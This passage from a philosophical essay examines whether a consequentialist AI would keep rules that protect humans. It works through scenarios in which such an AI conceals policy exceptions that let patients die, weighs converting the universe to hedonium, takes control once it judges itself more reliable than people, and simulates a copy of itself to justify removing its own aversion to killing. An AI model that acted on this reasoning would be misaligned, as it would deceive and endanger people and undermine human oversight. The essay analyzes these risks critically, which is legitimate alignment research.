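The second row is probably too favourable to the AI, because news of 10,000 killings would surely frighten people more than news of one. But the harm distrust can do is limited, and if the copies act quickly enough, they could do most of what they intended before anyone reacted.

### When people respond to the policy

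In these calculations, patients lose trust only when they discover something the AI has done. They could also respond to what they know about how it decides. If its developer has announced that it maximizes the good, a patient can work out that it will let him die when this is best and nobody will notice. Yudkowsky's proviso was that a lone AI among humans must consider whether they would learn from its example, but these patients can predict what it will do without seeing an example.

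Suppose the AI will have 100 opportunities to commit the hospital act, each with a 0.01% chance of discovery. If patients respond only to discovered acts, the AI saves 400 lives and loses about 100 on average. If patients know the AI's policy, they stay away from the start and 10,000 die, while the AI saves at most 400. The AI would do much better with a known policy of treating everyone.

With more than 2,500 opportunities, the policy would save over 10,000 lives, enough to outweigh the loss, so on these numbers the 10,000 copies should sacrifice patients openly. But this overstates the gain, because the AI can't take organs from patients who stay at home.

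A more serious problem is that people respond to the policy they *believe* the AI has, so it could profess a strict rule and secretly make exceptions, much as Sidgwick recommended. Suppose it had 100 opportunities to break the rule, which would save 400 lives in total, and each act stayed hidden. Secretly making these exceptions would be expected to do more good than following the rule if the chance that anyone uncovered the policy was below 4%.

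Sidgwick's advice is difficult to follow once someone has published it. If people know that an AI is an act-consequentialist, its promise never to kill a patient gives them very little evidence that it won't, because it would make the same promise whether or not it meant to keep it. They would need a way to check its policy without relying on its word, and an AI that wanted their trust would have a reason to let them.

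But suppose the patients do check, conclude that the AI would never sacrifice a patient, and come to the hospital. When the sixth patient arrives, they already trust the AI, and one perfectly concealed death won't reduce that trust. An AI that counts only what its act will cause still has a reason to let him die, even though the patients would not have come if they had foreseen this.

### Deciding for every copy

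Preston Greene and Benjamin Levinstein propose a version of act-consequentialism that deals with this problem, though they designed it for another one. *Act Consequentialism without Free Rides* begins with Molly, who thinks Stephen would make a better president than Leopold. Her vote almost certainly won't decide the election, so she could do more good by staying home. But if all of Stephen's supporters reasoned this way, he would lose.

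Hare's demand that people universalize their judgments doesn't help, because it requires only the same verdict in similar cases. Molly can agree that anyone whose vote makes no difference may stay at home, but she still worries about what would happen if everyone stayed at home.

Greene and Levinstein's answer draws on decision theory. Imagine that Aomame and her psychological twin are in separate rooms and can't communicate. Each gets $5 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $10 and the other gets nothing. According to causal decision theory, Aomame should count only what her choice causes. She can't affect her twin's choice, and she gets more by defecting whatever the twin does, so she should defect. The twin reasons the same way, so they get $1 each.

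But the twins think alike, like two computers running the same program. If Aomame's way of deciding led her to cooperate, it would lead her twin to cooperate too. Greene and Levinstein call this an algorithmic dependence. Functional decision theory counts this dependence along with ordinary causes, so it recommends cooperating.

Functional decision theory ignores some correlations that evidential decision theory counts. Suppose a gene both protects people from kidney disease and makes them inclined to take vitamins, while the vitamins themselves do nothing. People who take vitamins are then healthier on average, and evidential decision theory can recommend buying them because it counts this correlation. Functional decision theory doesn't, because a person's genes don't depend on how she decides.

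Greene and Levinstein's generalized act-consequentialism keeps the usual criterion of rightness but uses functional decision theory to calculate expected consequences. The value of an act *a* is the sum, over every possible state of the world *s*, of

P(*s* would be the case if my procedure chose *a*) × V(*a*, *s*)

where V(*a*, *s*) is how good the outcome would be. The states include what other agents do when they decide by the same procedure.

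People rarely think exactly alike, so the theory needs a standard for how similar two decision procedures must be before one choice counts as depending on the other. Greene and Levinstein let theorists choose a standard that matches their moral convictions. The theory fits the hospital AI better than it fits Molly, because exact copies of an AI facing the same situation meet even the strictest standard.

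It also changes the case of the patients who checked the AI's policy. Their prediction depends on how the AI decides. If its procedure led it to let the sixth patient die, accurate inspectors would have foreseen this and the patients would have stayed away. The AI must therefore count the lives lost through their distrust, even though its act comes later and nobody will discover it, so with 100 opportunities it should treat everyone.

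The theory also protects patients when many small violations add up. Suppose 1,000 copies can each commit the hospital act. Nobody would notice one extra death in the mortality figures, but people would notice 1,000, and the resulting panic would kill 10,000 people. A copy that considers only its own act expects to save four people without causing a panic. If all of them reason this way, they save 4,000 people and cause 10,000 deaths. On generalized act-consequentialism, each copy should refuse.

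In the earlier case of 10,000 copies with a 0.1% risk each, a copy that expects the others to follow the rule and counts only the effects of its own act expects a net loss of six lives, so it refuses to let its patient die. A copy that counts the effects of all the copies' acts expects a net gain of about 30,000 lives and lets its patient die. The generalized theory therefore makes the killings right, although the ordinary theory would make a single copy's killing wrong if the others followed the rule.

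Greene and Levinstein accept results like this. In one of their examples, Jimmy is tempted by a can of cola from a company whose mining makes people sick. If enough people decide the way he does, their refusals would amount to a boycott, so he shouldn't buy it. If very few do, buying the cola still has the best consequences, and someone who cares only about consequences should resist feeling indignant about the purchase. By the same reasoning, if things still go best when every copy kills its patient, a generalized act-consequentialist has no objection to the killings.

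The theory doesn't require all the copies to treat their patients alike. In another example, Umberto thinks there will be an environmental catastrophe if more than a third of people like him have children. Under the best procedure, each of them has children only if their desire for children is in the top third. The 1,000 hospital copies could do something similar. If only the 100 with the most to gain let a patient die, they would save at least 400 lives, and the deaths might be too few to show up in the figures.

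Generalized act-consequentialism therefore supports whichever shared procedure does the most good, which may involve sacrificing some patients. A right not to be killed for one's organs would protect the sixth patient no matter how many other copies were deciding at the same time. Greene and Levinstein set out to explain what is wrong with free-riding, not to defend rights, so the lack of such a right isn't a failure by their standards.

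### When the agent no longer needs people

A selfish AI would stop caring about human trust once it could run its own factories and power stations, but an impartial consequentialist AI would still care, because it counts the 10,000 deaths as bad whether or not those people were useful to it. Self-sufficiency alone therefore doesn't defeat the assurance argument.

An AI's power can still weaken this argument. In the example, distrust kills people because they can act on it by avoiding hospitals. An AI that could treat them at home, with or without their consent, would prevent most of those deaths. If the loss fell from 10,000 lives to 100, the secret hospital act would be expected to save lives overall whenever the chance of discovery was below 4%. If the loss fell below four, the AI wouldn't need to keep the act secret. People's fear would still count as a harm, but the AI might find it easier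 to calm them than to give up the act.

A powerful AI might also need the trust of other AIs. This would give it a reason to keep its agreements with them, but those agreements need not protect humans.

Assurance matters least in the hedonium case, because nobody would be left afterwards to lose trust. People could respond only in advance, by refusing to build the AI or to give it power. On generalized act-consequentialism, the AI would have to take that refusal into account if its makers could predict what it would do. But suppose a universe of hedonium would be worth 1,000 times as much as a future in which the AI left people alone, and that an AI its makers stopped would achieve nothing. On this view, the AI should still convert everyone unless its makers would have foreseen this and stopped it more than 99.9% of the time.

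## Whether the best rules would protect human beings

Premise 3 of the indirect argument is that the best rules protect human beings. The argument needs this premise because the rules an AI has reason to follow might do little for people. Consequentialists have long defended a similar claim about the rules humans follow among themselves, usually in terms of rights.

### Rights that rest on consequences

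Mill thought that to have a right is to have something that society ought to defend one's possession of. The only reason he could give for this was general utility, and the benefit he had in mind was security. He argued that people can do without most other goods or replace them, but if anyone stronger could take everything from us at any moment, only the pleasures of that moment would be worth anything to us.

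Philip Pettit develops a related idea in *The consequentialist can recognise rights* (1988). Some goods depend on other people not calculating what would be best. If your neighbor decides each morning whether harming you would be for the best, you don't have the standing of someone he wouldn't consider harming, even if he always leaves you alone. A consequentialist who values that standing therefore has a reason to stop deciding case by case whether to harm people.

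In *The Moral Foundation of Rights* (1987), Wayne Sumner holds that a moral right is a conventional right, one that a society's rules confer, whose existence best promotes the consequentialist goal. *Consequentialist Rights* (1989), a critical notice of the book, objects with the case of an evil genius who will kill the entire population if any society's rules give people a right to worship freely. It is then best if no society has such rules, so on Sumner's account nobody has a moral right to worship freely. *Consequentialist Rights* argues that people could still have that right.

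A consequentialist can reply that the best rules would protect humans. But on that view, humans' rights depend on which rules do the most good. If the best rules for a world full of AIs gave humans no right to life, an AI that killed them would not be violating such a right.

David Lyons doubts that utility can support real rights even among humans. In *Can utilitarianism justify legal rights with moral force?*, Mintoff explains Lyons's objection with the example of Mary, who rents a house with a private driveway. Late one night a neighbor parks there without asking, to save himself a long cold walk. Suppose he gains 3 units of well-being, and there is a 5% chance that Mary will need her car and lose 20 units as a result. Her expected loss is 1 unit, so parking there does more expected good than harm.

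Lyons thinks Mary's right should still count against him. A right with moral force sets a threshold, so some reasons that would otherwise justify using the driveway are not enough. An emergency can meet the threshold, so an ambulance driver may block the driveway. But if utility is the only basis for judging acts, a net gain of 2 is enough to justify using it. Utilitarians can justify having a law that gives Mary the driveway, because lawmakers can't foresee every case and a law full of exceptions would work badly, but it doesn't follow that they can justify obeying that law in this case.

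Premise 3 can survive this objection because it requires only that the best rules set a high threshold against harming people. Rule-consequentialists can add that acts which break those rules are wrong. In *Types of Intuition* (London Review of Books), Thomas Nagel says that violating someone's right seems wrong in itself, and not just because it breaks a valuable rule. He asks whether this is an illusion built into our moral psychology. If consequentialism is correct, it probably is an illusion, and people's protection depends on what the rules achieve.

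So it matters what counts as a loss under the theory. Frey (1984), in *Utility and Rights*, explains why critics think classical utilitarianism gives the wrong account of killing. Under that theory, killing is wrong partly because of its effects on other people, which may be absent, and partly because the victim would have gone on having pleasure. But if someone else comes into existence and has as much pleasure as the victim would have had, the total is no lower. The worry, as Frey puts it, is that people matter in this theory as interchangeable containers of pleasure.

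Among humans this rarely makes a difference, because a murderer can't produce a replacement adult, but an AI that could create digital minds might produce a million replacements.

### Hare's two islands

Hare's *What Is Wrong with Slavery* (1979) shows how much a utilitarian case for protecting people can depend on facts about them. Hare imagines an island called Juba, where a benevolent elite runs slave plantations for everyone's good and forbids cruel punishments. The people of neighboring Camaica are free but so poor that many try to become slaves in Juba.

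Hare accepts that it might be right not to abolish slavery in Juba. He denies that we can learn much about real slavery from this case, because masters with human nature would be unlikely to stay humane, and their consciences would gradually become corrupt. In practice, slavery causes far more misery than it prevents. That is reason enough to bring people up to find it abhorrent and not to reconsider whenever someone claims to have found another Juba.

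This is a strong argument about human masters, but some of the facts it relies on might not be true of an AI ruler. An AI need not enjoy dominating anyone, and power need not corrupt it as it corrupts people, though it might have learned similar tendencies from them. It might also manage better than any human elite, and could perhaps run Juba the way Hare imagined it, with the people under its control healthier and richer than people who governed themselves.

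People generally hate being under someone else's power, even when that person treats them well. They would hate it under an AI master too, so a rule against enslaving humans would still do some good. But an AI could weaken even this reason for the rule by hiding its control or by changing what people want. Williams's aliens proposed something similar when they offered to rid humans of their prejudices painlessly.

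An advanced AI would probably have little need for human labor, but it would have more need for the land, energy and matter that humans use. Hare's argument also depends on both parties being able to benefit from resources to roughly the same degree, as a master and a slave can because both are human. A rich master who takes a poor man's food usually gains less than the poor man loses. If the taker could get a hundred times as much well-being from the food as the poor man, the utilitarian case against taking it would be much weaker.

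### Super-beneficiaries

Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a digital mind that gets far more well-being from a given resource than a human does. They prefer it to Robert Nozick's older term "utility monster", which they consider pejorative.

They describe several ways such minds could arise. Digital minds might need much less to live on. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could keep ten digital minds running for a year, it would support 120 months of life instead of one. Digital minds might also feel pleasure more often or more intensely, because evolution shaped human pleasures to encourage reproduction rather than to make people happy. A person stops enjoying food once she is full, but a digital mind wouldn't have to work that way.

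The problem remains even if we reject hedonism. Digital minds could have desires that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a desire for there to be at least fourteen stars. If friendship, knowledge and achievement are good in themselves, digital minds might also have more of those than humans.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a simple utilitarian view would require us to give super-beneficiaries everything once they exist, and to let humanity perish if it is no longer useful. They don't endorse this, but they point out that ordinary rules of fairness could lead to a similar result.

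For example, suppose that eight billion people each receive a basic income of $10,000 a year, for a total of $80 trillion. Eight trillion digital minds then come into existence, with an equal right to the income. If the total stays the same, everyone now gets about $10 a year. That may be plenty for a digital mind, but a person would starve. The rule against discrimination, which protected people when they were the only claimants, harms them once they are a tiny minority.

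One remedy is to limit how fast digital minds can multiply. Shulman and Bostrom think this need not be discriminatory, because we would surely accept similar limits for humans if anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They suggest prospective parents might have to post a bond large enough to support their offspring.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ideas. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual who benefits more than any human, but one of their reasons for expecting super-beneficiaries is that digital minds will be numerous. The distinction doesn't matter to a total utilitarian, since a trillion modest benefits can add up to as much as one enormous benefit, but it matters to someone who thinks claims should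 be compared one person at a time. On that view, if no digital mind needs your house more than you do, none has a stronger claim to it, however many copies there are.

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. A total utilitarian should consider this about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary humans might find it at least 90% as good as having everything themselves, because advanced technology would make this small share far larger than all of today's wealth.

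### The charge that utilitarians would replace humanity

*Suicidal Compassion*, a guest essay published by AI Frontiers in September 2026, attacks this line of thought and the people who find it persuasive. It argues that total utilitarianism could recommend replacing humans with happier AIs, and that many people at AI companies hold or lean toward that theory. The essay calls their influence an insider threat and suggests that the US government should eventually block it.

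The essay describes the 0.01% share as a terrarium. It objects less to the size of the share than to what the share reveals about utilitarian priorities. Nobody can control the future precisely enough to guarantee the compromise, so utilitarians may have to choose between making human survival more secure and making an enormous amount of well-being more likely. If the public voted to keep humans in control of society, a utilitarian who thought this would prevent trillions of happy lives might be tempted to release an AI that could take over, even at some risk of human extinction.

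Much of this correctly describes the theory, provided that AIs can be conscious and can get much more well-being than humans from the same resources. Shulman and Bostrom say nearly the same about the simple version of utilitarianism.

The evidence about people is weaker. The essay cites an estimate that about 10% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AIs would be morally superior, but this comes from one person, Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley. The essay also lists personal ties between AI company staff and the effective altruism movement, but these are weak evidence of what any of those staff would do, and it concedes that perhaps none of them would endorse extinction.

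A utilitarian could also reply that replacing humans soon would be too risky. Suppose an AI is 90% confident that the minds it plans to create would be conscious. If it goes ahead and is wrong, it fills the universe with machines that feel nothing, whereas waiting would give it a chance to discover the mistake and look for a design that works. Waiting could therefore save up to a tenth of the future's value, and the AI might lose very little by it, since the resources will last for billions of years. This is a good reason to wait, but it protects people only until the AI has settled whether the new minds would be conscious.

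Another reply comes from indirect consequentialism. Moore warned about people who strongly want to make an exception but have little evidence that their judgment is reliable. People who want to override a public vote because they are sure they know better are in that position, so utilitarians have good reason to oppose breaking laws or deceiving the public in such cases. This reply defends human utilitarians better than it defends the theory, since an AI might have much better evidence.

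The essay recommends a theory called Eigenism, under which each individual should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. This explains why parents are permitted to favor their children, and humans to favor humanity. But an AI that followed Eigenism might be more closely connected to other AIs, especially copies of itself, than to any human. Even when humans follow the theory, it may protect people less than it seems to. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if people are permitted to favor members of their own community, they may end up favoring the AIs they work with every day over human strangers on the other side of the world.

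### How much depends on the theory of the good

The essay is about total utilitarianism, but a correct consequentialism could take another form. In *Which consequentialism?*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) call attention to consequentialism's "free variables", the questions a consequentialist has to answer before the theory gives definite instructions. These include how bad an hour of pain is compared with how good an hour of pleasure is, whether a preference matters if the person never learns whether it was satisfied, and whether to add up well-being or average it.

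Human consequentialists disagree about these questions but mostly behave alike. According to a summary of the paper on the online forum LessWrong, it would be a mistake to expect the same of machines. Research in moral psychology suggests that people usually reach moral judgments by unconscious intuition and justify them afterwards. A hedonist and a preference utilitarian may both refuse to kill because both were brought up to find killing horrible. A machine with only the explicit theory would have no such intuitions to correct it.

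The table compares four theories of the good, assuming that digital minds could benefit far more than humans from the same resources.

| What is good | Should the AI create super-beneficiaries at humans' expense? | What if they already exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Total pleasure minus suffering | Yes, if they would be conscious | Give them the resources |
| Total satisfaction of preferences | Yes, if satisfying new preferences counts as a gain | It depends on how to compare the strength of different minds' preferences |
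| Well-being, with priority to the worse off | Probably, if creating good lives counts as a gain | Favor humans when they are worse off, unless digital minds would gain enough more |
| The well-being of existing people only | No, if it would harm people who exist now | Count them along with everyone else |

Preferences are hard to compare between agents, because an agent's choices show how much it wants one thing relative to another, but not how strong its desires are compared with another agent's. One solution is to give every agent an equal say. This would stop a digital mind from gaining an advantage just by having very strong desires, but as Shulman and Bostrom point out, it could give a simple system such as a digital thermostat the same say as a person.

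Giving priority to the worse off helps humans more. Suppose the moral value of a life is the square root of its well-being. Raising a person from 9 to 16 adds one unit of value, since the square root goes from 3 to 4. Raising a digital mind from 10,000 to 10,201 also adds one unit. The person's gain of 7 therefore counts as much as the digital mind's gain of 201, or about 29 times as much per unit of well-being. But if the same resources could give the digital mind 120 times as much well-being as they give the person, the digital mind should still get them.

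Giving priority to the worse off can also work against humans. Developers might routinely erase digital minds after a day to make room for newer versions. If dying young is a great misfortune, these minds could be far worse off than people who live for eighty years, and priority would strengthen their claim.

Concern only for existing people gives humans the best protection in the table, at least at first. It provides no reason to fill the galaxy with new minds and a strong reason not to kill existing people. But it provides little reason to ensure that people exist in later centuries. An AI could give everyone alive a long and excellent life and persuade them all not to have children. Humanity would then die out without any existing person losing anything she wanted.

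The protection also ends once digital minds exist, because they are then existing beings too. Some could gain a lot from extra resources even if no new minds were created. A digital mind that ran a thousand times faster would experience a thousand years of life in one year. Anyone relying on this theory to protect humans therefore has to be careful about which minds come into existence.

### The price of protection

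None of these theories gives humans special weight, but a rule that protects them might still be worth having if it sacrifices little value. Suppose the value of the future is proportional to the resources that go to super-beneficiaries. Reserving 0.01% of those resources for humans would then reduce that value by 0.01%, or slightly less, since humans would get some well-being from their share.

To justify this, the reserve has to achieve something. Perhaps it makes people less likely to resist, and so lowers the chance of a war in which everything is lost. Let *r* be the share reserved and *s* the chance that the future goes well if there is a reserve. Let *d* be the amount by which the reserve lowers the chance of losing everything. With the reserve, the expected value is *s* × (1 − *r*). Without it, the expected value is *s* − *d*. The reserve does more good if

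*d* > *r* × *s*

| Share reserved for humans | Reduction needed if the future is almost certain to go well with a reserve | Reduction needed if it has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 percentage points | 0.002 points |
| 1% | 1 point | 0.2 points |
| 50% | 50 points | 10 points |

Almost any benefit would justify reserving 0.01% for humans. Reserving half would normally be justified only if giving them less would probably lead to disaster. So even if the best rules give humans a share, it may be small.

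Shulman and Bostrom defend their compromise as a way to guard against moral error, respect moral pluralism, take account of game theory, and be politically realistic. D'Alessandro notes that Bostrom's rationale was different in his earlier discussion of hedonium, where he stated only a preference. The newer reasons are more useful to the indirect argument because an impartial AI could accept them.

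Game theory and politics give an AI a reason to keep the reserve only while people can still interfere. The possibility of moral error could give a reason even to an AI that nobody can resist. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 1% chance that human extinction would make the whole future worthless. Keeping the reserve gives up 0.01% of the future's value but protects against a 1% risk of losing all of it, so the expected benefit is about a hundred times the value given up.

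This assumes that the AI can compare how much is at stake on different moral theories. Shulman and Bostrom mention that some ways of handling moral uncertainty imply the opposite, that the AI should spend everything on super-beneficiaries even if it thinks this is unlikely to be best. The theory that promises the largest gain can dominate the calculation. And if the AI has no moral uncertainty and no rivals, even a reserve of 0.01% is a pure loss, which could be larger than everything humans have ever had.

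How much an AI would give up by protecting people also depends on what it can reach. If it can settle other galaxies, it can leave the Earth alone and lose almost nothing. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so people could keep all of that light while the AI used nearly everything else the Sun produces. But if the AI is still confined to the Earth and leaves people 0.01% of the land, eight billion people would share about 15,000 square kilometers, at more than half a million people per square kilometer. Protecting people properly during this period would take a large share of the resources within the AI's reach, even though it might take very little in the long run. An AI that expected to leave could treat this loss as temporary, but it would also have to count any delay to its expansion.

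### Keeping people alive and leaving them in charge

A rule against killing people or taking their homes might therefore sacrifice little enough value to be among the best rules, but a rule that leaves people in control of the future could sacrifice much more.

Suppose humans have a permanent veto over what happens to the rest of the universe, and there is a 30% chance that they would never allow super-beneficiaries to exist. Other things being equal, the veto reduces the future's expected value by 30%, which is 3,000 times the reduction from the 0.01% reserve. To be justified, it would have to prevent a comparable expected loss. It would be worth having if an AI that acted alone had a 40% chance of ruining everything and human control would avoid this, but not if the chance were only 1%.

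While nobody knows how reliable an AI is, the best rules could well require it to obey people. Once it has good evidence that it is more reliable than they are, its moral theory gives it a reason to want different rules. The AI Frontiers example of a vote to keep humans in control fits this pattern, because a total utilitarian has much less to lose from letting people decide for the next hundred years than from letting them decide forever.

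This suggests an intermediate rule, under which the AI may not take control without people's consent but may keep trying to persuade them. If people would probably agree eventually, little is lost by following the rule. If they would probably refuse however long the AI waited, nearly as much is lost as under a permanent veto. A very persuasive AI could also get people to consent to something they didn't understand, so the rule would have to restrict how the AI persuaded them.

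People could live well without being in charge. Shulman and Bostrom compare a protected human population to other minorities whom many people think it right to support at considerable expense, including the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. But rhinos have no say in whether their protection continues, and humans who had given up control would be just as dependent on the AI. A rule that protected only their lives would not let them correct the AI if it later decided to stop protecting them.

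### When preventing disaster overrides rights

Even a strong rule against killing needs some exceptions. If a terrorist were about to release a virus that would kill a billion people, most people would want an AI to stop him, by killing him if necessary. Hooker's disaster rule allows for this.

The rule could also remove most of humanity's protection, depending on what counts as a disaster. In ordinary speech, it is a disaster when people die or suffer terribly, but not when happy people who might have existed never do. Shulman and Bostrom report, however, that on many views that value creating good new lives, failing to populate the future with super-beneficiaries would be an existential catastrophe. If an AI counted that failure as a disaster, the exception would apply, and the rule against killing would no longer prevent the AI from converting the galaxy into hedonium.

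A high threshold wouldn't solve the problem. Even if an AI had to expect a net gain of a billion lives before it could kill anyone, creating hedonium would easily meet that threshold. The rule would have to say that only harm to beings who already exist, or who will exist anyway, counts as a disaster. Rule-consequentialists have some reason to word it that way. People could hardly feel secure if they knew an AI might kill them to make room for happier beings, whereas the exception for terrorists makes nearly everyone safer.

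But this wording fails if enough digital minds already exist. Suppose a trillion of them will shut down tomorrow unless they get the energy that people use to grow food. A trillion deaths would be a disaster on anyone's view. Rule-consequentialists could reply, as they do about transplants, that the exception would apply too often. But in the transplant case, that reply depended on the harm people would suffer if they couldn't trust hospitals. If there are a hundred digital minds for every human, human fear is a much smaller part of the total, and the exception might do more good than harm.

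It would be better to prevent the shortage. A rule against creating minds without securing the resources to support them, like the bond that Shulman and Bostrom suggest, would protect both humans and the digital minds. The rule would have to be in force before anyone created the trillion minds.

### Creatures too weak to resist

Part of the case for rights among humans is that people can retaliate. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans but too weak in body and mind ever to make humans feel the effects of their resentment. He thought our humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they could have no rights or property. In his view, justice arises from its usefulness to those who live under it, and the strong would gain nothing from it in this case.

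Humans could one day be the weaker creatures in Hume's argument. An impartial consequentialist AI would still have to care about them, since it counts their suffering whether or not they can do anything about it. But Hume's argument would weaken every reason for human rights that depends on bargaining, retaliation or mutual advantage. That would leave something like Hume's gentle treatment, which an AI could satisfy by being kind to people for as long as they existed and then replacing them painlessly.

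Hume also warns that Europeans' great superiority over American Indians tempted them to imagine that the Indians were too weak to have rights, and that they threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. The Indians were not in fact that weak, but the Europeans found it convenient to think so. An AI might avoid this mistake if it wasn't biased in its own favor, but a rule that protected the weak however weak they were would protect people even from a biased AI.

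Such a rule could also benefit the AIs. If newer digital minds keep replacing older ones, every digital mind can expect to become one of the weaker creatures eventually. A rule against eliminating minds just because better ones are available would give them all some security, and it would cover humans too. This may be the best reason to think premise 3 could hold in a world where humans are neither powerful nor useful. But it depends on digital minds caring about their own survival. A designer who wanted the highest total could build minds that don't care whether they are replaced, and those minds wouldn't need the rule.

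## Whether an agent would keep a rule after its reasons lapse

Suppose the best rules protect people and an AI has adopted them. Premise 4 of the indirect argument is that the AI would keep following them. If the AI adopted a rule only because following it does more good than calculating, it needs another reason to keep the rule once that stops being true.

### Rule worship

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), the philosopher J. J. C. Smart accused rule-utilitarians of rule worship. They presumably recommend rules because they care about human happiness, so he asked why they would want someone to follow a rule when she knows that breaking it would do more good.

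Rule-utilitarians might reply that following the rule does more good in most cases, but the agent is deciding about only one case. They might also say that it is better for everyone to follow the rule than for nobody to, but some people can follow it while others don't.

Smart's charge of rule worship applies to an agent who knows that breaking a rule would be better. He describes a man who has informally promised to take the worse paid of two jobs. If the man calculates, he may underestimate the harm of breaking his promise and overestimate the good he could do with the better paid job. Trusting the rule may therefore bring him closer to what an unbiased act-utilitarian would recommend. Smart thinks Moore exaggerated when he advised people never to break such rules, but he doesn't accuse Moore of rule worship, because Moore had a utilitarian reason to distrust people's judgment.

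An AI with a 10% false-alarm rate can refuse to kill one person to save five without worshipping a rule. When it concludes that killing would do good, it is right only one time in twelve, so it doesn't know that this case is an exception. An AI that was right 999 times in 1,000 couldn't defend its refusal this way, so Smart's charge of rule worship gets stronger as the agent becomes more accurate.

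### Lyons's collapse argument

Perhaps a rule-utilitarian could avoid the complaint by improving the rule, but David Lyons argued in 1965 that this leads back to act-utilitarianism. As Smart summarizes the argument, if breaking a rule in certain circumstances has the best consequences, a better rule would include an exception for those circumstances. Once every such exception is included, the two theories permit the same acts.

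This treatment does not seem to work for some rules. A lawn can survive a few people walking on it but not a crowd, so "keep off the grass" seems like a good rule that some people should break. Lyons answers that crossing the lawn after many others have done so differs from crossing it when few have, and the rule can depend on the number. Smart thinks cases where each person must act without knowing what the others will do need a separate analysis, but otherwise he goes further than Lyons. He suspects that an adequate rule-utilitarianism would have only one rule, to maximize probable benefit, because no list of exceptions could cover every situation that might arise.

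In the hospital, the rule "treat everyone in your care" would become "treat everyone in your care, unless a patient's organs would save five others and nobody will find out".

One reply, from Hooker, is that the burden of learning ever more complicated rules eventually outweighs the benefit. Suppose the most useful exception would save 100 lives a year, the next 50, the next 33, and so on, with the *n*th saving 100/*n*. If the effort and confusion caused by each exception are as bad as losing five lives a year, the best code has 20 exceptions. If they are only as bad as losing a twentieth of a life a year, it has 2,000. If exceptions cause no effort or confusion, the best code includes every useful one, and Lyons is right.

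This reply is weaker for an AI, which might remember 2,000 exceptions as easily as 20 and could pass them on to every copy of itself. It is stronger if we consider the patients, who need to predict what the AI will do and can't remember 2,000 exceptions themselves. But a secret exception gives patients nothing more to learn. Hooker's publicity requirement would exclude secret exceptions, though someone who cares only about results needn't accept that requirement.

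Even rule-consequentialists find it hard to resist adding exceptions. Hooker discusses a rule that requires everyone to make some sacrifice for the environment. Douglas Portmore objected that you would lack sufficient reason to comply if nobody else did and your sacrifice would achieve nothing. Parfit replied that the best code would include a rule against making sacrifices that do no good. That is sensible, but Lyons could ask why we should not add more exceptions.

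Hooker also answers the charge that rule-consequentialism is incoherent. The charge would succeed if rule-consequentialists were committed above all to maximizing the good, but they might instead accept the theory because it fits their moral convictions better than its rivals do. Hooker cites Susan Wolf's suggestion that the point of morality as a practice could be to bring about the greatest good without this being the point of anyone's life.

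An AI with that attitude could keep a rule without being confused, but it would do so because it cared about acting on justified rules. The indirect argument was supposed to show that even an AI that cared only about results would keep the rule.

### Two levels in one mind

Hare relies on moral training to make people feel repugnance at breaking their principles, and they can't get rid of that feeling just because they hear an argument against it. Railton likewise wants dispositions "sturdy" enough for people to act on them even when they know something else would do more good.

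Bernard Williams doubted that someone could have such dispositions while believing that their purpose is to produce good results. In his half of the book with Smart, he compares a time-saving rule to a company's procedure for sending out gas bills. If stopping the process to correct one bill costs more than the mistake does, the company should let the bill go out. But once someone has stopped and noticed the mistake, that money is already spent, and the company might as well correct the bill. Likewise, if a rule is useful only because it saves time, an agent who has noticed an exception has no reason to follow the rule in that case.

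A busy doctor may never notice the exceptions to a rule, but an AI would notice many of them if it could estimate the consequences of all its actions with almost no effort.

Smart wanted utilitarians to have warm, spontaneous feelings, like those of a man who sees that his wife is tired and offers to wash the dishes without calculating whether this is for the best. Williams replies that you can't genuinely be spontaneous in this way while reassuring yourself that you are acting for the best. He later criticized Hare's theory in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). His essay on Sidgwick, *The point of view of the universe* (Williams, 2009), describes the problem as a dissociation between the theory that justifies a person's dispositions and the dispositions that make her who she is. If Hare's agent is one person, she has to forget the theory she accepts on reflection when she acts.

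An AI could be better than any human at two-level thinking in one respect, because developers might be able to separate the levels more cleanly. One system could review the principles while another acted on them without access to the reasons for the review. Developers could also freeze the second system's training, so that nothing it concluded while in use would change its dispositions.

But the system that reviews the principles has to think critically, and it needn't feel any repugnance at killing. If it decides that a rule is no longer useful and can change it, the other system will start acting on the new rule. The separation keeps the AI from making exceptions in the middle of its work, but not from abandoning the rule altogether.

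An AI could also be worse than people at keeping the levels of moral thinking separate. Someone brought up to find killing horrible can't look up how her parents did it, and she can't remove the feeling to see what happens. An AI with access to its training records might learn that its developers gave it an aversion to killing because they expected it to miscalculate. It could then run simulations with a copy that lacked the aversion. If the copy seemed to save more lives, the AI would have a consequentialist reason to remove its own aversion.

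Firm dispositions are easier to justify in people because people can't adjust themselves very precisely. Parfit imagines parents whose love for their children switches off whenever several strangers' lives are also at stake. This might make things go better, but he thinks human beings can't love this way. If an AI's aversion to killing could switch off in exactly the cases where killing did the most good, that would be better, according to its consequentialist theory, than an aversion that never switched off.

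### How a rule expires

Suppose the hospital AI adopts a rule against killing when its false-alarm rate is 10%, and the rate then falls to 1%. At 10%, in the original model of 1,000 cases, the AI can defend its way of life because 63 people would die without the rule. When it reevaluates at 1%, it finds that following the rule loses 26 lives it could have saved. Railton's condition is that an agent would change a way of life it no longer thought defensible. To meet that condition, the AI has to look for a better way of deciding, and acting on its calculations is one. The patients then lose their protection because the AI has become more accurate, even though their own position hasn't changed.

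Sturdy dispositions would not prevent this. Juan may keep his devotion to Linda because any other character available to him would do less good over his life, but the improved AI has a better alternative. Railton couldn't exempt the AI's rule from this comparison, because he thinks a consequentialist who recommends a way of making decisions regardless of its consequences is contradicting himself.

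Railton admits that even committed sophisticated consequentialists won't always meet his condition, partly because they lack information. An AI might therefore keep an outdated rule for years without realizing it. This would be good for the patients, but their safety would depend on the AI's ignorance.

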